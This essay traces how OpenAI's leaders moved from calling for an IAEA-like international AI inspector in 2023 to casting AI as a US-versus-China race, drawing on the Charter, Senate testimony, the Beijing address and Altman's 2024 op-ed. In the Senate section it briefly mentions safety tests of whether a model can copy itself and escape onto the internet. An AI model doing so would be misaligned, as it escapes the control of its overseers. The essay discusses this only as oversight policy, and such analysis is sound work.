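# How OpenAI's leaders moved from appeals for global cooperation to a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI

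## What should a reader know about OpenAI, the IAEA and US–China rivalry over AI?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its leaders' advice to governments on how the world should handle advanced AI has changed since 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), three of the company's founders wrote that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear sites around the world. In policy proposals sent to the White House in March 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted American-led AI that "continues to prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (Lehane, 2025). The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.

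Less than two years after OpenAI's founders asked competing developers to submit to a common inspector, Lehane asked the US government to help American companies beat Chinese ones. OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds, or they may have held both views all along and chosen the one that suited the audience. A company can want a lead now and an inspector later, and the founders did write "eventually", referring to systems that did not yet exist. Other companies made a similar shift. In the week of Lehane's letter, Axios (2025) observed that the top AI companies had gone from begging for regulation to promoting the policies they needed to grow and to beat China.

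In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that he expected periods when the company would have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

### OpenAI and its Charter

Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers and engineers launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Musk, Altman, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and other donors committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work for the benefit of humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a return. It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

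The Charter followed in 2018, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026). It is a short page of principles and still the best place to find OpenAI's promises to outsiders. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this. It said its main fiduciary duty, the duty to put another party's interests first, was to humanity. It also promised to cooperate with other research and policy institutions and to help create a global community to work on AGI's problems together.

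The most unusual promise was to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before OpenAI did, and to start assisting it. OpenAI feared that the last stretch before AGI would turn into a race with no time for safety work. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or name an outside judge to decide which laboratories qualify. The promise could cover a careful Chinese laboratory, since nothing in the Charter limits it to American ones, but one could also argue that no laboratory under the CCP's authority has the right values. Lehane's letter therefore does not plainly break the Charter, though it departs from the reasoning behind the clause. In 2018 OpenAI treated a race as a danger to safety, whereas Lehane cited the race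 with China as a reason to relieve American developers of state regulation.

The Charter also contains the beginnings of the later position. In it, OpenAI argued that policy and safety advocacy would not be enough, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence on how AGI affects society. A developer that believes this will always have a reason to keep up with the leader, whoever that is.

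The Charter's clause on assisting a rival was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Altman did not repeat it in the principles he set out that April, and Desmarais took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That slightly overstates the evidence, since OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter.

### The commercial arm

The non-profit soon found that it could not pay for the computing power it wanted. In March 2019, when it had around 100 employees, it announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that it called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise the money while serving its mission. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, whose board kept control. Investors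 and employees agreed in writing that the Charter came before their financial stake. OpenAI also strengthened its earlier promise about rivals, saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors then got nothing.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. The essay, by a scholar of non-profit accountability, also compares OpenAI's tax filings and finds that the company removed the word "safely" from the mission statement it gives to the tax authorities.

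In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised again and dropped the cap. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company legally required to consider interests besides its shareholders'. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent, worth about $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft's at roughly 27 percent. Current and former employees and other investors own the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation still appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them. In 2026 the company, by then valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

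None of the 2015 and 2019 announcements or the Charter mentions China, the United States government or democracy as a form of state. By 2025 the rivalry appeared even in OpenAI's letters about its own legal structure. OpenAI explained that year why the non-profit would stay in control, and followed a sentence about its commitment to safety with one about making sure that democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI.

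### Who speaks for OpenAI

Altman and Musk were co-chairs when OpenAI was founded. Musk left the board in February 2018, and Altman had become chief executive by 2019. Greg Brockman came from the payments company Stripe and was at first OpenAI's chief technology officer. He was its president when he signed the 2023 essay and still held that post in November 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, the third signatory, is a machine-learning researcher who was OpenAI's first research director and later its chief scientist. He has since left, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

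Lehane is a political strategist rather than a founder or scientist. He worked in the Clinton White House and later ran policy at Airbnb. He signed the March 2025 letter as Vice President, Global Affairs, but Axios called him chief global affairs officer that same week, and he also had that title in November 2026 (Jolyen, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). His job is to win governments over, so one would expect a letter from his office to use the language of the administration that receives it. He opened the March letter with a quotation from President Trump. The difference in authors cannot explain the whole change, because Altman had made a similar argument under his own name in a July 2024 newspaper article.

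### How the IAEA works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which OpenAI's founders took as their model, grew out of a speech President Eisenhower gave at the United Nations in 1953. Governments set it up in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and to check that countries do not divert it to weapons.

The IAEA inspects a state with its consent, under a safeguards agreement the state has signed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign an agreement covering all its nuclear material. The state declares what material it holds and where, provides design information for its plants, and reports changes as they happen. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find on site. They weigh and sample material, check the accounts, and leave seals and cameras behind. These checks work because nuclear material is physical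 and hard to make. The agency plans its inspections around fixed quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount it assumes someone could use to build a bomb.

A state can leave things out of its declaration. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors found its declared material in order. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples.

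If inspectors are obstructed or find material missing, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can find the state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency's own powers end there. It has no police and cannot fine anyone, close a plant or force entry. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, including China and the United States, can veto a decision.

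The IAEA can raise the alarm early and credibly, but what happens next depends on the powerful states. North Korea showed how much a determined state can get away with. It refused a special inspection in 1993, expelled inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Iran's case went differently for a time. After the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted unusually close inspection in a deal that the United States left three years later.

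The treaty is an awkward model for AI because it does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises, which include China and the United States, to accept inspection. Both countries have signed voluntary agreements under which they choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. The IAEA has therefore never had to inspect the two leading powers' most advanced projects whether or not they agree, as an AI agency would have to do from its first day.

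The founders also wanted their agency to have powers that the IAEA lacks, such as the power to restrict how widely a company deploys a system. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* noted this gap at the time, citing a TechCrunch report that a body modeled on the IAEA might be unable to shut down a company that broke the rules.

### Frontier models, open weights and chips

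"Frontier AI" means the most capable models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model that year but is now far behind the frontier. In their 2023 essay, the founders used "superintelligence" to mean future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

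A model consists largely of its weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on data. OpenAI keeps the weights of its frontier models on its own servers and lets customers use the models over the internet, so it can cut off a user or a whole country. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Nobody can recall the copies, so an international inspector could do little about a dangerous model once its weights were public.

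OpenAI once had this worry about GPT-2, an early language model. Altman now calls the worry misplaced, though he says the company learned from it to release its systems step by step. Lehane was troubled by the same technology because he thought the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". His evidence was R1, a model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek had published in January 2025, and which he rated at best on par with several American models.

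Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the most advanced ones come from a supply chain that the United States and its allies dominate. Washington had begun using this advantage before OpenAI's founders wrote their essay. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. On 7 October the Commerce Department introduced export controls in line with this goal. Sellers now needed a licence to ship the best AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, to China, and the department would normally refuse to grant one. It also restricted the sale of advanced chip-making equipment and required Americans to get permission before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

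The controls required a licence for a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its A100 and sold the modified chip to Chinese customers as the A800. The Commerce Department closed this loophole a year later. China's government complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, accusing Washington of abusing export controls to keep its technological supremacy.

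In July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. By 2030, Chinese AI was to reach a world-leading level and China was to become a main centre of AI innovation. Lehane described this as a CCP "determined to overtake us by 2030". He was right about the date and the ambition, but he left out that the State Council also wrote of deeper international cooperation on AI laws and rules.

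Chinese officials who read the founders' proposal in May 2023 had already faced the chip controls for seven months. They also had little direct experience of OpenAI, which did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. The state's internet filters blocked OpenAI's site, and Chinese firms were building substitutes, such as Ernie Bot, which Baidu presented in March 2023. OpenAI had little business in China to lose by siding with Washington, and appealing to Chinese researchers would not have won it many customers there either.

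## What did Altman propose to the world, and to China, in 2023?

In 2023, Altman held up the IAEA as a model for governing AI at a US Senate hearing on 16 May, in a post with Brockman and Sutskever on OpenAI's website on 22 May, and at a conference in Beijing on 10 June. Each time he wanted some international control over the most powerful systems, but he was less consistent about why other countries would accept it. On the website he relied on agreement, while in the Senate he pointed to American power over chips and the companies that use them.

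### The founders' plan

In *Governance of superintelligence*, a short OpenAI web page, the three founders gave their first thoughts on coordination among the leading developers, an international inspector, and the research needed to make a superintelligence safe. They described the research only as an open problem that OpenAI and others were putting a lot of effort into.

They wanted the leading developers to coordinate so that safety work could keep up and society would have time to adjust to the new systems. They suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that included many of the existing efforts. Alternatively, the developers could agree to limit how fast the most capable systems improve each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement.

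The founders did not choose between a joint project and a speed limit. A joint project would end the race among its members, but governments would first have to settle where to put the computers, who would hold the weights and who would decide on releases. A speed limit would leave the companies separate, but someone would have to measure capability precisely enough to tell whether a model had improved by more than the year's allowance. The founders proposed no such measure, nor did they say whom the limit would bind. If it covered only the frontier, a Chinese laboratory that was behind could improve at full speed until it caught up. If every developer had the same yearly allowance, whoever led at the start would stay ahead. The founders wrote of growth "at the frontier", which fits the first reading, but they did not elaborate.

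The founders were more specific about the agency, which would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed their systems and how they secured them. The founders thought that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way" and gave some hope that the idea was workable. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries would then write them into their own rules. The founders set no dates for these steps and did not explain how national rules would grow into an international authority.

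The founders wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk, the risk that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity, and to leave other matters, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to each country. This would have made the agency easier for Beijing to accept, since China's government could have kept censoring chatbots. At the Senate hearing, Senator Chris Coons complained that the Chinese insist on AI that reinforces the core values of the Communist Party. The proposed agency would have had no authority over that, and China probably would not have joined if it had.

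Companies and open-source projects would need no licences or audits to develop models below a "significant capability threshold". The founders judged that existing systems, including the GPT-4 model OpenAI had been selling for two months, carried risks in line with those of other internet technologies.

They also argued that superintelligence was worth building because it would make the world much better, and that stopping it would be risky and difficult because the rewards are huge, the cost of building it falls every year and a growing number of developers are trying. They wrote that a ban would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might not work.

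This argument also weakens the case for their own agency, which would have to find anyone who broke its rules. The founders could answer that an inspector only has to watch the few projects that can afford to train a frontier model at any one time, while a ban would have to hold against everybody permanently. But if a given capability gets cheaper every year, the agency must either inspect more and more developers or raise its threshold and let through models that it once thought dangerous.

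The founders mentioned neither China nor the United States, only "major governments around the world". They wanted inspections for "any effort" above their threshold, so a superintelligence built in San Francisco would need an inspector just as much as one built in Beijing. They also wanted people around the world to "democratically decide" the limits of AI systems, by which they meant public participation, not a bloc of countries.

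### What Altman told the Senate

Six days before the founders published their plan, Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. Before Altman spoke, Senator Josh Hawley asked in his opening remarks whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

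In his opening statement to the Senate, Altman said it was essential to develop powerful AI with "democratic values in mind, and this means that US leadership is critical" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He went further in his written testimony, committing OpenAI to working with American policymakers to maintain US leadership in key areas of AI. He also asked them to consider how to apply licensing worldwide and to examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms" (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He mentioned neither China nor the IAEA there, but both came up when the senators began asking questions.

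Senator Dick Durbin asked what good a US agency would do against AI from abroad. Marcus answered that the world needed an international body and that he hoped the United States would lead it. Altman added that the United States should act first but that an effective system had to be global. He admitted that this sounded naive, and cited the IAEA as proof that countries had done it before. He said it was feasible because of the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive AI chips, and "the power the US has over these companies". With these, he said, the United States could set "international standards that other countries would need to collaborate with".

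Altman's Senate proposal would reach a global system by a different route from the one OpenAI's founders described on its website six days later. The founders wanted companies to act voluntarily first, then countries to legislate, and an international authority to follow. Under the Senate proposal, Washington would write the standards and other countries would adopt them because they depend on technology it controls. This could work on a country that wants American chips and can buy them. It works badly on China as long as the October 2022 export controls deny it the best chips anyway, because China then loses nothing by refusing the standards. To change that, Washington would have to offer to sell the chips to countries that accept inspection, which Altman did not suggest.

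Senator Lindsey Graham told Altman that a world organisation would never get this right unless it did something about China. Altman replied that it did not have to be a world organisation, but there had to be some standard or set of controls with "global effect". He did not explain how such controls would apply to China without its agreement.

Altman also made the argument that OpenAI later pressed in its 2025 letter. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new regulator, Altman said that America had to continue to lead. The first danger he named was that regulation might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Welch's question had not mentioned China. When Welch said he would be more confident in an American agency than in international discussions, Altman said he believed "there's a way to do both".

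But he made this point briefly, and most of what he asked for that day would have constrained OpenAI. When Senator John Kennedy asked for concrete rules, Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale and could take the licence away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be easiest to write into law, but that he would prefer to define the threshold by what a model can do, such as change people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

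Some of the senators emphasized the race more than Altman did. Hawley asked about an open letter, signed by Marcus and thousands of others, that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman thought the letter framed the issue wrongly. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but safety standards mattered more to him than a pause of a set length. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, objected that "we have adversaries that are moving ahead". Senator Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race."

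In his opening statement, Marcus instead suggested a neutral, international organization like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but focused on AI safety. Scientists at CERN do research together, whereas IAEA inspectors check what others have built. The founders' joint government project would have been closer to Marcus's idea than to the agency people remember from their post.

In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers of 22 June to senators' follow-up questions, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models. He compared this to the licences that airlines, drug makers and banks need, and asked that any such system keep the disclosed information secure. He wanted governments to harmonise efforts including the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, and "other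 global initiatives" that he did not name. He gave no Chinese example, although he had given his address to Beijing twelve days earlier. However, Senator Kennedy had asked him only what Congress should consider.

### The statement on extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories put this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Global Times (2023), a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that Altman was among the hundreds of industry leaders who signed.

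Signing the statement did not commit anyone to supporting an agency, a licence or a limit on the speed of development, or to a view on which country should lead. But it matters to the argument about rivalry, because if AI could cause human extinction, it threatens the winner of a race as well as the loser. Someone who believes this can still want America ahead, on the grounds that American developers would be more careful, but then has to explain why they would use their lead to slow down instead of extending it. Altman did not explain this in 2023. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later cited both the statement and his Senate testimony in a letter to him.

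### The Beijing address

Altman spoke by video link on 10 June to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. China's Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's local government support the academy, as Zheng reported in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*. Global Times called it "a private non-profit organization", which may describe its legal form but obscures its close ties to the state. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had named the academy as one of the three frontrunners in AI innovation, so Altman was addressing a competitor of OpenAI.

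Altman appeared in a forum on AI safety and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Before the event, Longport (2023) called it his first address to a Chinese audience. The programme also had the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in conversation with Yao Qizhi, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Geoffrey Hinton, another winner, was to give the closing speech, and Yann LeCun also took part. About a dozen prominent people from the United States and Britain attended, according to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*. TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations* noted that the Chinese speakers included people from Baidu, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek and Huawei, which was already on a US blacklist.

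Altman asked the researchers in the audience for help with alignment. He said China had "some of the best AI talent in the world" and that a problem this hard needed the best minds from everywhere. He hoped Chinese researchers would "make great contributions here". He cited the IAEA as an example of the world coming together to oversee nuclear power, and called for international cooperation to build trust in the safe development of AI "in a verifiable way". He acknowledged that "great powers may have their share of differences", but said they had found ways to cooperate on what mattered even in the most difficult times.

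Neither Zheng nor Global Times reported that Altman mentioned American leadership in the speech, though he had called it critical at the Senate hearing less than a month before. A company can compete with Chinese laboratories and still want their help in preventing a catastrophe. But Altman mainly told each audience the part of his position it would like to hear. His Senate testimony was public, so people in Beijing could also read what he had said there.

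His request was also less generous than it may have sounded, because OpenAI would profit from the work he was asking for. Alignment research makes AI products better as well as safer. In his written testimony, Altman explained that OpenAI has people rate its models' responses to teach the models to respond in a way that is "safer and more useful". If Chinese researchers published better methods, OpenAI could use them in ChatGPT. Chinese companies could learn from OpenAI's published methods in the same way.

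In Beijing he also said that OpenAI planned to publish more of its models as open source as part of its safety efforts, but he named no model and gave no date. A few weeks earlier in London, he had warned that open-source development lets users remove a model's safeguards, according to Fortune China (2023). The two statements are consistent if he meant to publish only weaker models, which the founders had exempted from their agency, but an audience in Beijing could easily have taken the promise to cover more. OpenAI gave the weights of its most powerful models only to Microsoft, partly to protect its intellectual property.

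The two reports quote him at length but mention no practical offer to China. He did not propose a joint laboratory, invite Chinese inspectors to OpenAI or promise to make ChatGPT available in the country, and neither report records any comment from him on the chip controls. He had no power to lift export controls or China's internet filters. But OpenAI had just brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. He could have offered to share the results of such tests with the academy, or asked its researchers how they tested their own models. That would have been a small start on the voluntary stage of the founders' plan, and OpenAI could probably have done it without a treaty.

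### Objections to an IAEA for AI

The most obvious difference between AI and nuclear energy is that inspectors can count nuclear material, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights onto a few hard drives and leave the original in place. The founders therefore proposed tracking the chips and electricity used to train frontier models, because both leave traces. An inspector who knows where the chips are can monitor the projects that might build something dangerous.

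This answer works well for training but poorly afterwards, because running a copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it, and the inspector may never find the copy. The threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose the agency inspects every project that uses more than 100 units of compute, and that each year developers learn to reach the same capability with half as much. After three years, a model that once took 100 units takes 12.5, so someone can build it without being inspected. The IAEA doesn't have this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't halve every year. Altman told Ossoff that a compute threshold would have to change as algorithms improved, which is why he preferred to define it by capability. But nobody can be sure what a model can do until a developer has trained it, so the inspector would arrive after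 the model exists.

Countries that renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty got in return a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. The founders offered nothing comparable to a country that stays below their threshold. Their best defence is that the IAEA began work thirteen years before the treaty came into force, and at first inspected only what individual states had agreed to. An AI agency could also begin with willing members and decide later what to offer in return. Access to advanced chips would be the natural reward, and Altman came close to saying so when he spoke to Durbin about the supply chain.

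That might persuade Brazil or Indonesia, but China and the United States would each want to know that the other was following the rules. A better precedent is the treaty on medium-range missiles that Washington and Moscow signed in 1987, under which each side inspected the other's missile sites. Altman came close to citing it in Beijing when he spoke of great powers that cooperated in difficult times. The treaty also better reflects how hard the task is, since the two countries reached it after decades of arms talks and could at least count each other's missiles.

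Blumenthal doubted that any regulator could keep up. Without money and scientific expertise, he told the witnesses, "you guys will run circles around 'em", and he listed the IAEA among agencies that had had failures. Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they are supposed to watch. Altman's proposal of independent audits partly addresses this worry, because the regulator would not have to rely on the company's word or on its own staff alone. When Kennedy asked who was qualified to run such an agency, Altman offered to send recommendations, which did not help his case.

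The objection most specific to OpenAI is that the founders set their threshold above everything the company was selling. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences he had in mind were for systems closer to AGI, not for what models could do in 2023. He could therefore ask for strict regulation without risking any of his current business. In the same month, he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union over rules on how companies' systems are used. Marcus raised a different concern, that rules can keep small companies out by being so burdensome that only large ones can comply.

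Altman's best reply to the charge that he wanted to use regulation against small competitors is that a high threshold would have spared them, whereas a low one would have served that aim better. He told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and not on start-ups or open-source projects. OpenAI would also have been among the first to cross a high threshold, so the proposal could have burdened it heavily later on. Because those burdens all lay in the future, his sincerity is hard to judge from the 2023 texts alone. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew (2025) reported.

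## What did the July 2024 op-ed say, and how much of the earlier position did it keep?

For eleven months after his Beijing address, Altman kept recommending an international agency for the most powerful AI. On 25 July 2024 he published an opinion article in the Washington Post, "Who will control the future of AI?", where he described such an agency as only one possible model. He now saw the main task as keeping the United States and its allies ahead of authoritarian governments. He still wanted countries to cooperate on AI, but mainly inside a US-led coalition.

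### What Altman said between Beijing and the op-ed

Bill Gates released a podcast conversation with Altman on 11 January 2024, according to Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024). In it, Altman said that a global body like the IAEA "could make sense" for extraordinarily powerful future systems. Gates answered that stopping the entire world from doing something dangerous would almost require a global government, and that countries already struggle to cooperate on climate and terrorism. Altman was more hopeful and said he had found "almost universal support" for the idea when he met heads of state on a trip around the world, as Fox Business' *Bill Gates floats 'global government' during discussion of AI regulation with Sam* reported. He spoke of a trip "this year", so they probably recorded the conversation in 2023. Support for the idea does not commit a country to accepting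 inspections, and Altman did not say whether he had asked anyone in Beijing.

In February 2024, Altman spoke by video link to the World Governments Summit in Dubai. He repeated his call for a body like the IAEA and said that within a few years the world needed "an action plan with real buy-in" (Associated Press report in Newsday, 2024). He also suggested that the United Arab Emirates could serve as a "regulatory sandbox" for testing AI technologies and later lead the way on global rules (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*). The Emirates are an autocracy that tightly controls speech, and Altman made this suggestion five months before he warned about authoritarian AI in the July op-ed.

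Altman raised the idea of an international AI agency twice more in May. At Harvard on 1 May he called an IAEA for advanced AI "quite compelling", according to HKS Student Review's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He said that anyone who owned one of, say, the ten systems in the world above a threshold would have to accept something like weapons inspectors. He admitted that the plan would fail if people could build AGI on a laptop, which he doubted but could not rule out.

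DailyAI's *Sam Altman says international agency should monitor AI models* (2024) reports that Altman, on the All-In podcast, called for an international agency to ensure "reasonable safety testing" of the most powerful systems. He would have been content with an agency that looked only at models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion. He said this would protect start-ups, but it would probably also have exempted every model then on sale, including OpenAI's. He preferred an agency to detailed legislation because he thought any rules written into law would be wrong within 12 months, a remark also quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says the AI revolution should face regulations like*.

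Altman came closest to the op-ed's position on 7 May, in an online conversation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In the transcript, Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), he placed OpenAI "clearly on the side of the US and our allies". But he also wanted AI to benefit people who live under governments the company disagrees with. He said OpenAI debated how to balance these aims "all the time" and had no answer.

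Speaking for himself and not for the company, he then said he would like a coalition led by the United States, "but a fairly broadly inclusive one". He thought other countries would resent a rule that only Americans may build AI data centres, so members could build their own. Everyone would accept "rules of the club" for the most catastrophic potential harms, as countries have done with nuclear material. Asked about China, he predicted many important disagreements with its government, but he believed that both sides wanted to reduce catastrophic risk and that "we should try really hard" to agree on the highest-level safety issues.

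The US-led coalition was therefore not a new idea in July. Altman had proposed it in the same weeks that he was still calling for an agency, and he seems to have seen no conflict between them. On 30 May, at a United Nations summit on AI, an interviewer asked him whether existing frameworks, such as the one for nuclear weapons, were useful models. Altman did not mention the IAEA and said that OpenAI had no strong recommendation, according to an automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). This is at most weak evidence that he was losing interest in the agency, because he had first established that the question concerned AI as a huge economic force in the long term, which is not what he wanted inspectors for.

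### The two futures

In the op-ed, Altman called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and described two possible futures. In one, the United States and allied nations develop a global AI and spread its benefits. In the other, "nations or movements that don't share our values" use AI to strengthen and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote, as quoted by Ma (2024) in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*.

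Fourteen months earlier, the founders had suggested a third option, a joint project set up by major governments. Altman could reply that somebody still has to lead such a project. But at Brookings he had talked about an agreement with the Chinese government on catastrophic risks, and his description of the two futures gives no hint that such an agreement was possible.

He argued that the American lead was "far from guaranteed" because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up with the United States and overtake it. As evidence he cited Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world", and China's aim to be the global leader by 2030. Both are evidence that rivals want to win, but not that they are close to winning. Putin was speaking to students in 2017, and he also told them that he would not like to see anyone get a monopoly. China's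 target comes from the 2017 plan that Lehane would also cite.

The United States was far ahead of China in private AI investment, with more than $67 billion in 2023 compared with close to $8 billion, according to Stanford figures in Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the US has to do 4 things to prevent* (2024). Altman, however, was worried about what governments would spend.

Altman wrote that if authoritarian governments took the lead in AI, they would force American and other companies to share user data. They would also find new ways to spy on their own citizens, build cyberweapons to use against other countries, and keep the benefits of AI in science, health and education largely to themselves.

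### Security, infrastructure and commercial diplomacy

The first of Altman's four measures was security. He said American companies should protect their data centres against hackers trying to steal model weights and training data, and the government should help them do it quickly. He had given Brookings a good safety argument for this, that a single breach could undo much of the work of making an AI safe. In the op-ed, he instead said the aim was to ensure that "our coalition maintains the lead in current and future models".

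Altman next discussed infrastructure, which he called "destiny". He argued that early investment in fiber-optic cables and other broadband lines had put the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades. He wanted policymakers to work with companies to build far more data centres and power plants, which he said would create jobs across the country. He also wanted substantial investment in training researchers and engineers. The new construction would also solve a problem OpenAI had at the time. In May, Altman had said he felt fairly good about the supply of chips, but that finding the energy to run them and building the data centres both seemed hard.

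Altman's third measure was "commercial diplomacy", by which he meant clear rules on American technology abroad. He wanted Washington to explain how it would apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and to say which chips, training data and code companies could keep in the data centres that other countries were racing to build. He thought some code and data might be too sensitive to leave the United States. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described this as a call for additional export controls, which goes further than his request for "clarity". A company that wants to build data centres in the Gulf or Asia needs to know what it may ship there, whether the rules are strict or loose.

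Altman also argued that leadership in AI was about "exporting the values that the technology upholds", and he saw open-source models as a way to strengthen alliances, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future and urges US*. This broke more sharply with the 2023 position than anything he wrote about chips, because the founders had wanted to let each country decide what an AI may say. A Chinese official could accept a foreign inspector who checks whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but would hardly welcome a foreign model whose maker says it is meant to spread American values.

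### The fourth measure

The last of the op-ed's measures was to find new ways to set global norms for AI, with a focus on safety and a role for the global South. Altman mentioned his earlier proposal for an AI counterpart to the IAEA, but now called it "just one potential model".

Altman described two others, which Losey (2024) quotes at length in *The Future of AI*. One would link the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were setting up. These are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. There would also be an investment fund that countries "committed to abiding by democratic AI protocols" could use to expand their own computing capacity. Altman did not define those protocols, and Business Insider described the condition differently, as a commitment to developing AI safely.

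The fund fills a gap in the 2023 plan, which offered nothing to countries that accepted the rules but had no frontier project. It also resembles the bargain Altman sketched at Brookings in May, in which members of a club would get data centres in return for accepting rules. The May rules covered the most catastrophic harms, which any government has reason to fear, whereas in July a country had to sign up to democratic protocols. China could join under the May rules without changing its political system, but it is hard to see how it could join under the July rules.

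The other model was ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates internet names and addresses so that the same web address leads to the same site everywhere. The US government established it in 1998, and it is now an independent non-profit with representatives from around the world. One can see why Altman liked this history, in which Washington started an institution and other countries came to accept it. But ICANN has a much easier job than an AI inspector would. Hardly anyone needs to be forced to follow a common address system, because everyone who uses the internet gains from it, whereas an AI developer may gain a few months on its rivals by skipping a safety test. ICANN also does not inspect computers for dangerous programs, so its work would not show an AI agency how to do that.

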